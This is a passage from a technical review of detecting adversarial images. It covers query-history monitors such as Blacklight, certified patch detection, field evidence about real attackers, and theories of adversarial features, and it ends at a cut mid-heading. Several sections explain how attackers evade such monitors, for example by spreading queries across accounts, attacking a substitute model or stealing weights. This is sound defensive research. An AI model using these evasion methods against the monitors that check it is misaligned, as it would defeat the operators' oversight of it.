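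A variant called URejectron needs no labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training examples and disagree on many test examples, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. No one has to describe an attack or provide an example of one, so this is a proof that a form of detection without a rule can work against a fully informed attacker. The guarantee has several costs:

- It needs on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better in general. If d is one million, as it could be for a neural network, a bound of 10 percent would take nearly 7 billion of each. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require, but then the guarantee does not apply.
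- Each round needs the classifier with the fewest errors on a set of examples, and nobody knows how to find this reliably for neural networks.
- There is no fixed limit on the share of test examples rejected. If an attacker replaces half of them, the algorithm may have to reject that half.
- The verdict comes after a whole batch has arrived, and a share ε of the batch may still be wrong. In the interval example, this allows about 760 mistakes in 10,000, so an attacker who needs only one success is free to try.

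The last limitation makes the guarantee most useful against attackers who send many harmful inputs, such as spammers who find one image that a filter misses and send it repeatedly. The copies stand out as a group even though each one looks normal. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters by repeating images that the classifier got wrong, and most of the images that URejectron rejected were these repeats.

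URejectron has done badly on images with small changes. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) attacked a neural-network version of it in *Two Heads are Better than One* and measured robust accuracies of 72.1 percent on MNIST and 14.5 percent on CIFAR-10. The best setting on CIFAR-10 effectively switched rejection off, and the other settings left almost no robust accuracy.

Palumbo and colleagues combine access to the test images with Tramèr's construction, and consider only changes up to a fixed size. In theory, the combination tolerates changes three times as large as access to the test images does alone, and its error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the guarantee applies only if the learner finds a classifier that is sufficiently robust around every altered test image, and such a classifier may not exist.

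Their practical method, TLDR, trains a network adversarially on the training images and on the test images, using its own predictions as labels for the latter. It then rejects images close to a class boundary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 73.9 percent robust accuracy, below the limit of 79 percent from Tramèr's check. The researchers also removed each part in turn:

| | Without rejection | With rejection |
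|---|---|---|
| Trained on training images only | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| Trained on test images too | 51.6% | 73.9% |

Nearly all of the gain came from rejection, and seeing the test images added only 1.4 points. Palumbo and colleagues used a strong adaptive attack, but the defender trained the final network after the attacker had chosen the images. The attacker had to practise on simulated copies and never had the final network's parameters. Some of TLDR's robustness may therefore come from the attacker's limited knowledge.

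## The case for detection against attackers with limited access

Researchers who defeat detectors usually have the classifier and the detector on their own computers, so they can try as many attacks as they like without penalty. Someone attacking a commercial image service normally has neither. They can submit images and see the results, but they pay for each query and may lose their account. Supporters of detection argue that a monitor can be useful against this kind of attacker even if it fails against one with full access.

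An attacker's access is also limited when they can change only a small part of the image, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. A detector can use this limit even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works.

### Looking for a series of similar queries

An attacker who can't see a classifier's weights can still estimate its gradient by querying it. An attack called NES adds random noise patterns to an image and records the probability the classifier gives the chosen wrong class each time. Averaging the patterns, weighted by these probabilities, approximates the gradient. If the classifier returns only a label, NES estimates each probability by submitting more noisy copies and counting the labels. With its usual settings, it tries 4 noise patterns and submits 50 copies for each, so each step of the attack takes 200 queries.

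The boundary attack starts with a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, checking each time that the label is still wrong. Both attacks require submitting long series of nearly identical pictures.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for such series:

1. A small network, the similarity encoder, turns each submitted picture into a list of 256 numbers.
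2. The monitor finds the 50 most similar pictures that the same account has recently submitted, and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor reports an attack and the operator closes the account.

The encoder is needed because distances between pixels can be misleading. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it an L2 distance of 0.05 × √3072 = 2.77, although it still shows the same thing. The encoder therefore learns from pairs of pictures, by minimising

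‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²).

Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of two versions of one picture, such as a photograph and a slightly rotated copy, while e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different pictures. The first term pulls e₁ and e₂ together, and the second pushes e₃ and e₄ apart until the distance between them is at least m.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that only 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if someone submitted them in random order. This needs no attack examples, although the choice to measure similarity came from knowing how these attacks work. They then ran both attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, using only the labels:

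| Attack | Average queries needed | Average number of detections |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but only if the attacker could keep opening new accounts. The monitor needs 50 earlier pictures for a comparison, and it raised an alarm about once every 51 queries, almost as soon as it could. The boundary attack would cost about $22 at the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google then charged for a similar service. It would also use up 288 accounts, so the protection depends mainly on how hard or expensive it is to open one. Avoiding detection altogether would raise the estimated cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500.

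Tramèr's theorem covers only detectors whose output depends on the image alone, so it does not limit this kind of monitor. The monitor also uses the account's earlier queries, so the same image could pass as the first query and raise an alarm as the fifty-first. An attacker therefore has to hide the whole search as well as find an image that looks normal.

### Fingerprints of past queries

A monitor that checks each account separately can miss an attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each picture with everything that any customer has recently submitted. Comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took them 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints:

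1. It rounds the pixel values in steps of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale. Values of 110 and 118 become the same, so many small changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It applies a hash function to each window, which produces a random-looking number that nobody can easily turn back into pixels. The operator mixes in a secret random value, called a salt, so that outsiders can't compute the same numbers.
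4. It sorts the numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of any one stored fingerprint.

Each pixel value appears in at most 20 windows. If an attacker's change moves ten values across a rounding step, at most 200 of the 3,053 hashes change, and about 46 of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint should stay the same. Larger changes can alter most of the fingerprint, so the first and last pictures of an attack may not match. But Blacklight only needs each query to resemble an earlier one. In three attacks on ImageNet, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two random photographs.

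Two unrelated pictures could also match by accident. If D of their N hashes differ, Li and colleagues prove that the probability of a match is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), added up over k = 26, 27, …, 50.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the chance that more than 25 of 50 hashes drawn at random are shared. If two CIFAR-10 pictures differ in nine-tenths of their hashes, the bound is less than 1 in 10 trillion. If they differ in only three-quarters, the bound is about 3 in 100,000, which is too high to rule out accidental matches among a million stored pictures. False alarms are therefore most likely when customers submit similar pictures for ordinary reasons, such as frames from a fixed camera.

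Li and colleagues tested five attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Besides the boundary attack and two versions of NES, they used ECO, which does not estimate gradients, and HopSkipJump, a faster relative of the boundary attack. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Attack | Median queries needed without a monitor | Average queries before Blacklight's first alarm | Queries flagged by Blacklight | Queries flagged by the 2019 monitor |
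|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using probabilities | 1,961 | 2 | 98.4% | 1.8% |
| NES, using labels | 6,447 | 2 | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Boundary attack | 2,076 | 28 | 68.8% | 1.0% |
| ECO | 760 | 2 | 99.6% | 1.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 957 | 6 | 96.4% | 1.7% |

The last two columns matter because Blacklight recommends rejecting each flagged query instead of closing the account. An honest customer then loses one answer to a false alarm, and having more accounts doesn't help an attacker. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries under this policy, while 78 to 100 percent succeeded against the 2019 monitor. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older monitor because it clears its history after each alarm and relies on the operator to close the account.

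Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that later attacks designed to avoid such monitors have evaded several of them, including Blacklight. Their own monitor adds a second check. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the class probabilities should show a pattern over time that ordinary similar pictures lack. The monitor can therefore use a looser test of similarity, because the second check removes many of the extra false alarms this causes. It caught all the attacks in their tests with a false positive rate of at most 6 percent, while other monitors caught 97 percent with a rate of 42 percent. However, they assume that the probabilities for successive surveillance frames are independent, which seems doubtful when a scene changes slowly.

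### Storage, privacy and attacks without queries

A history of queries is cheap to store. Chen and colleagues estimated that a customer who used Google's full rate limit for 100 hours would submit 10.8 million pictures. The encodings of those pictures would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost about $0.14 a month to store. Blacklight's fingerprints take up at most 1.6 gigabytes per million pictures, and the operator can delete them every day and change the salt. An attacker could wait for each deletion before continuing, but even the fastest attack would then have taken about three years.

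Storing customers' pictures for longer than necessary is a privacy risk, which is one reason to keep only encodings. By design, an encoding still contains information about what a picture shows. Salted hashes reveal much less, although a shared database can still show that two customers submitted nearly the same picture.

A more serious gap is that an attacker who works on a substitute classifier may submit only the finished image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot detect this. They suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made against several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the success rate of transferred images from 73.8 to 14.4 percent for FGSM and from 59.1 to 16.4 percent for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These rates are hardly higher than the classifier's error on unaltered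 images, but the training nearly doubled that error, from 7.8 to 14.6 percent.

A query monitor also can't stop an attacker who will accept any mistake. If the classifier is 92 percent accurate, submitting about 13 ordinary photographs should be enough to find one.

### Certified detection of patches

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) relies on a patch leaving the rest of the picture untouched. It covers part of the picture with a mask slightly larger than the largest expected patch, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in every position. Wherever the patch is, some mask positions hide it completely, so the attacker cannot influence the labels from those positions.

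In the simplest version of such a detector, the system accepts a picture only if all the masked versions get the same label. Suppose the classifier gives a clean picture x its correct label y under every mask, and an attacker adds a patch to produce x′. Some mask m covers the whole patch. The two pictures differ only under that mask, so they look identical once it is in place, and

C(x′ with mask m) = C(x with mask m) = y.

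At least one of the labels for x′ is therefore correct. If all the labels agree, they are all correct, and if they disagree, the system rejects the picture. The system therefore can't accept a wrong label, however much the attacker knows or computes. This makes the third premise of the argument for the informed attacker false, because no picture within the attacker's reach has both a wrong label and a normal score.

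The method can require a lot of computation. According to *PatchCensor* (2021), a mask of side s on a picture of h by w pixels requires (h − s + 1)(w − s + 1) predictions, where s is two pixels more than the side of the patch. A 5-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 picture therefore requires 26 × 26 = 676 predictions. At least nine of these hide the patch completely, unless it is near the edge. A 32-pixel patch on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels requires 36,481 predictions. Moving a 39-pixel mask eight pixels at a time would reduce this to 625, but each mask would hide more of the picture.

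*PatchGuard++* (2021) masks the network's internal features instead of the pixels, so most of the computation runs only once. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchGuard++ uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small area of the picture. A patch can then affect only a few features, and the detector checks whether masking any group of features that a patch could affect changes the prediction.

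These guarantees lower clean accuracy somewhat, because a mask can hide the part of an ordinary picture that identifies the object, such as a dog's head. *PatchCleanser* (2021) tested the Minority Reports method on ImageNet with patches covering 2 percent of the pixels. When clean accuracy was about 84 percent, the guarantee covered about 60 percent of images. Other settings raised this to as much as 74.3 percent, but with lower clean accuracy. Even then, the method gave no guarantee for at least a quarter of the images, and an attacker could still force it to reject every picture. The option to reject brought almost no benefit in that test, since PatchCleanser's own method, which never rejects a picture, also guaranteed correct answers for about 60 percent of images at the same clean accuracy.

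More recent work tries to improve the masks and make certificates useful after deployment. *CertMask* (2025) looks for sets of masks with the best possible coverage. Certificates usually come from clean test images with known labels, but an operator has to judge images that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify such images and tests its method on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 against two earlier types of defence.

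The proof needs no examples of attacks, only a limit on patch size. It does not cover a larger patch, a second patch elsewhere or a faint change to the whole picture.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples outside research. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. They found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples.

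They also studied a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of them before finding 100 that might be adversarial. Most of these used simple tricks that don't require a gradient, like those spammers and phishers have used for decades. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20.

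This is useful evidence about common attacks, but it could easily miss rare and successful ones. The sample included only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have left out any page that made the detector confidently give the wrong answer. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't be certain how a particular page was made. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

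Their study also describes how Facebook detects spam. The system checks whether the activity is automated, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a normal user's. Classifiers that examine the content come last. An earlier check may therefore stop an attacker who sends thousands of similar pictures, and the attacker usually can't tell which check was responsible.

But some attackers need very few queries. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, and the winners used only 320 queries. That is 32 per page, fewer than the 50 earlier pictures that Chen and colleagues' monitor needs before it can raise an alarm. The winners relied on their knowledge of web pages, whose hidden code offers more ways to make changes than a photograph does, so the figure may not carry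 over to images. The query count also doesn't measure human effort, and two people worked until the end of the 42-day contest.

Industry surveys show little concern about these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning. In a 2022 study, practitioners generally reacted to the idea of countermeasures by asking "Why do so?" The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got through. These answers are better evidence about companies' priorities than about attackers, because a company that does not look for adversarial images is unlikely to report any.

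There is little newer evidence to settle the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this. Lists of "real-world" attacks can also mislead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that it is unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously. In a later version of the paper, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models, since other design choices can reduce the risk.

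Self-driving cars are a harder case, because an attacker can fool one without access to its software. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, compare eight kinds of attack and conclude that a car's sensor inputs are the most exposed. Patches, printed signs and lights are cheap, and an attacker can use them against many vehicles. In one experiment they describe, researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. A query monitor would have nothing to detect, and the patch guarantee would not apply if the light covered more of the sign than the mask does.

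The evidence on vehicles comes from researchers' demonstrations, which do not always work well on commercial systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports signs that consistently fooled one such system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks always succeeded against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that these systems store the locations of signs they detect, so briefly hiding a sign from the camera may not be enough.

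### How long secrecy lasts

Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay safe even if an opponent knows everything about it except a secret key. Defences that depend on an attacker's ignorance violate this principle, and the attacker may eventually learn how they work. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests showed that an attacker who knows a detector's design can often evade it by practising on a copy. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a study of mobile apps in which 41 percent of those using machine learning did not protect their models at all. Gupta and Passerone note that stealing the machine-learning model from a car is hard, but an attacker who succeeds can reuse it against many vehicles.

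Apruzzese and colleagues reply that security is a matter of cost. No defence stops every attacker, and companies should deal first with the most likely attacks, so a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth its cost. This is a good reason to add a cheap query monitor to a commercial service. The argument is weaker where a single successful attack could be disastrous. It may also weaken over time, because attackers use simple tricks while these still work, and if defenders learn to stop them, gradient attacks will become more attractive.

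Blacklight's design is public, and only its salt must stay secret. The operator can change the salt every day, but the classifier's weights are much harder to replace. An attacker who steals the weights can run the whole search on their own computer and submit only the finished image, so Blacklight has no earlier queries to compare it with.

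## Whether adversarial images are abnormal in themselves

If an attacker submits just the finished image, the monitor can judge only that. A good enough monitor could catch every image that fools the classifier if all such images must be abnormal in some way. But if only the images from common attacks are abnormal, an attacker can avoid the abnormality by searching differently. Two apparent signs of attack have already proved unreliable. An attacker can leave the borders of MNIST digits alone instead of greying them, and most attacked CIFAR-10 photographs did not have low kernel density.

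### Low probability under a model of natural images

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested directly whether adversarial images are improbable. They trained PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable an image is, on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. It goes through the colour values in order and predicts each one from those before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

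A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 such factors, so an attack that lowers each one by 1 percent would make their product about 26 trillion times smaller.

Song and colleagues attacked a classifier with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and found that PixelCNN systematically assigned the altered images lower probabilities than clean ones. PixelCNN was given no information about the attacks or the classifier. To turn the probability into a test, they count the training images that are no more probable than the new image. If T of N training images meet this condition, the p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). For example, if 4 of 999 training images do, the p-value is 0.005. The test worked best on FGSM and BIM. Images from DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack were closer to normal but still differed clearly as a group.

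They concluded that classifiers fail on adversarial images because training includes so few examples from this improbable region, but their own control experiment makes this doubtful. Random noise of the same size also made photographs improbable, yet the classifier labelled 87 percent of the noisy ones correctly but none of the BIM images. Improbability alone therefore doesn't make a classifier fail, and a monitor that relied on it would flag many harmless noisy photographs.

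The test is also one-sided. Song and colleagues noticed that PixelCNN makes it easy to detect changes that lower an image's probability, but not changes that raise it. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of image model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. A monitor that flagged only improbable images would accept nearly all the house numbers.

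This can happen because the most probable images need not be typical ones. Suppose someone draws 3,072 independent numbers from a standard bell curve. The most probable outcome is all zeros, but the Euclidean distance between the drawn list and all zeros is almost always close to √3072, or about 55, so a draw near all zeros practically never happens. A monitor could flag images that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable, but an attacker who knew this would aim for images with a probability between the two cutoffs.

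Song and colleagues doubted that an attacker could make an adversarial image probable, because the changes that raise an image's probability have little to do with those that change its label. They had also built a defence that repairs each image before classifying it, by moving it towards a more probable one. This raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0 to 46 percent, and their attempts to attack the combined system failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that reduced this accuracy to 9 percent. That attack targeted the repaired image's label and not the probability test, so it doesn't prove that adversarial images can be probable, but it weakens the evidence that the combined system is hard to attack.

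### Errors among natural-looking images

Feinman and colleagues reasoned that adversarial changes push an image off the surface formed by natural ones. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) tested this and found that ordinary attacks push images off the surface, but that adversarial examples also exist on it. To find these, an attacker can use a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The attacker slightly changes those numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce.

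These results depend on how well the generator represents natural images. A small change to the generator's input can also alter many pixels, so the images may not fit a small L-infinity budget. Resistance to these images was closely related to accuracy on new images. They seem to be much like the ordinary mistakes a classifier makes on unseen photographs, except that someone searched for them deliberately.

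Newer generators let an attacker create adversarial images without starting from an original. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) describes these "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which look realistic and still fool the model. They have no perturbation budget because there is no original to stay close to, so a monitor that looks for traces of a small perturbation may find none.

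Even small perturbations may not need a special explanation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same problem. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat, and someone adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value of a CIFAR-10 photograph. If 1 percent of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original, an L2 distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy is about 24 times farther away, at a distance of 5.5. Even a low error rate under noise therefore means that some misclassified images lie very close to the original, and explaining them doesn't require unusual pockets of error around each image.

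### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from an image. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

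average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

A feature is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can manipulate it to mislead the classifier.

To show that such features exist, they trained networks on images whose labels look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
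2. Choose a wrong class for each training photograph and alter the photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it that class.
3. Replace the true label with the wrong one.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on clean photographs with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set is a collection of cats labelled "dog" and similar mistakes. On CIFAR-10 the changes had an L2 size of 0.5, or about 2 of the 255 steps if spread evenly. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real photographs. The results were:

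| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. The last row gives the result for a training set in which, for example, every cat is labelled "dog". A network that learns what cats look like from this set will call clean cats dogs. The trained network still labelled 43.7 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

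In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept only the features an adversarially trained classifier used, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks are likely to find the same useful patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

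### What this leaves for a monitor to notice

On this reading, an altered cat image that a classifier labels "dog" contains genuine evidence of a dog, and the classifier uses that evidence much as it does for real dogs. A monitor that looks for unusual processing would then have trouble detecting the image. Functional attribution's high scores on PGD images, however, suggest that the processing is unusual, though those attacks were not designed to evade the method.

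How much remains to be noticed depends on the other features. Suppose a classifier uses two independent ones:

- "shape", with an average of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and a standard deviation of 1
- "texture", with an average of +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs and a standard deviation of 0.03.

An attacker takes an image of a typical cat and changes only its texture, by 0.2, to match the dog average. The image's squared Mahalanobis distance is (0.2/0.03)² = 44 from the cats and 2² = 4 from the dogs, so the classifier labels the image "dog". About 14 percent of real dogs are at least this far from the average dog, so a monitor with a 5 percent false positive rate would accept the image.

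Suppose there are ten independent shape features like the first. The altered cat is still closer to the dogs, at a squared distance of 40 from them and 44 from the cats, so the classifier still labels it "dog". But only 5 percent of real dogs exceed a squared distance of 20, so the monitor would easily flag it. The attack uses an ordinary, useful feature in both cases, but it is detectable in the second because so many other features still match a cat.

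The theory of Ilyas and colleagues therefore weakens the case for detection but does not refute it. They prove a related result for classes whose data follow a bell curve, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one the data imply. For a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. In the example, the texture is easy to exploit because it varies so little that a tiny change has a large effect on the classifier.

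### Objections to the feature theory

Some of the new networks' accuracy may have come from features that people can see. A perturbation towards "dog" can make an image very slightly more dog-like in an ordinary sense, and when the wrong labels are random, nothing else in the training set contradicts this. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model using only features that were provably robust. After training on the random-label set, it reached 23.5 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, so that experiment overstates how much the networks learned from features people can't see. On the set with fixed wrong labels, it reached only 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so the objection doesn't undermine the more striking result from that set.

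A more basic objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for changes that fool one classifier f but not ten others trained for the same task, by minimising

L(f, x′, t) + average over the ten others of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where t is the wrong label and y the true one. The first term fools the target classifier and the second keeps the others right. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, shifting each class to the next one on the list:

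| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong label from a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images, judged by true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network, judged by shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to recognize what people see in them but assigned it the wrong labels. It learned almost nothing from the perturbations, although they fooled the target classifier nearly every time.

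Nakkiran also built a task with no subtle patterns to exploit. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A network that had memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Training for only one pass through the data avoided the problem, which shows that the vulnerability in this case came from overfitting.

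In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs won't remove the ones that do. They also point out that Nakkiran's images hardly transfer, as their theory predicts. Both sides can be right, so a monitor may have to catch both images that exploit useful features and images that exploit bugs. Nakkiran pictures the bug-like part of a perturbation as pointing away from the surface of natural images. If so, that part may be easier to detect, but the experiments did not include a detector.

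Eric Wallace suggested that the new networks might simply be copying the first classifier, which supplied their labels. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the new network has a different design. The new network must then be picking up the features themselves, which would not help it with clean photographs unless they were useful.

It is less clear how useful non-robust features are outside labelled training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested them with methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, training on images with only robust features gave at least 79 percent of the accuracy of training on ordinary photographs with every method. For non-robust features, the figure fell to 31 percent with the worst method. Adversarial examples also transferred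 poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for labelled training. This gives some hope that a monitor could catch adversarial examples by consulting a second model, provided that the second model was trained by a different method and the attacker isn't also attacking it.

### Overlapping features

Another theory attributes adversarial examples to how networks store information. A layer can represent more features than it has activations if the features' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Ordinary images contain few features at a time, so the overlaps cause little interference, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the apparent strength of the "dog" feature.

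Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial networks with more overlap were easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In real networks, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but does not conclude that it is necessary.

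If this theory fully explained adversarial examples, attacked images should activate unusually many features, and a monitor could count them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to count active features in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD images 351, but FGSM images activated only 128. The count therefore clearly distinguishes PGD images from clean ones but is almost useless for detecting FGSM images. In the artificial networks, adversarial training removed most of the difference, so that clean and attacked inputs activated similarly few features.

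### Detectors on standard and robust classifiers

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found a similar pattern in an exploratory test on image classifiers, using tools from its work on anomaly detection in language models. The Mahalanobis distance of an image's activations detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer. On an adversarially trained classifier, it did no better than chance, and a second method, which estimates how much parts of the network affect the output, did slightly better than chance.

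EleutherAI's short summary, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, calls detection "relatively easy" but leaves out the result for the robust classifier, which matters more for this question. To fool a robust classifier, an attacker may have to make the image look more like the wrong class, even to a person, and its activations would then be less unusual. In that case, adversarial training would make successful attacks rarer and the remaining ones harder to detect. Another possible explanation is that a robust classifier labels many attacked images correctly, and a detector has little basis for flagging those. EleutherAI doesn't report the attacks' success rate, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right. It also didn't attack the detectors themselves, so even the 0.8 applies only to an attacker who is unaware of them.

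In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later stated the assumption behind this work, which is that anomalous inputs produce statistically outlying behaviour. In their tests on language models, the best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another, and no detector worked on every task. The assumption seems to hold often, but not reliably.

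A larger comparison covers detectors designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a fabric shown to a classifier of animals. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 of these "out-of-distribution" detectors on attacks aimed only at the classifier. The table gives the AUROC for five of them on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 for PGD and FGSM:

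| What the detector measures | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Overall size of the logits (energy score) | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Distance to the nearest normal activations | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Against PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06. They ranked almost every attacked image as more normal than almost every clean one, probably because PGD makes the classifier unusually confident. Their scores still separate the two groups very clearly, so a monitor that also flagged images for being too typical would catch many of these attacks without having seen an example. But an attacker who knows about the monitor can create images that the classifier labels with ordinary confidence, as Tramèr and colleagues did against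 the noise test.

The Mahalanobis results show most clearly that a detectable trace can come from the particular attack rather than from adversarial images in general. Mahalanobis distance separated PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on DeepFool images, even though DeepFool fooled the classifier every time. An attack can therefore succeed without making this distance abnormal, even when the attacker isn't trying to avoid detection by it. Other detectors, such as those that simplify the image, may still catch DeepFool.

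### When the label should change and does not

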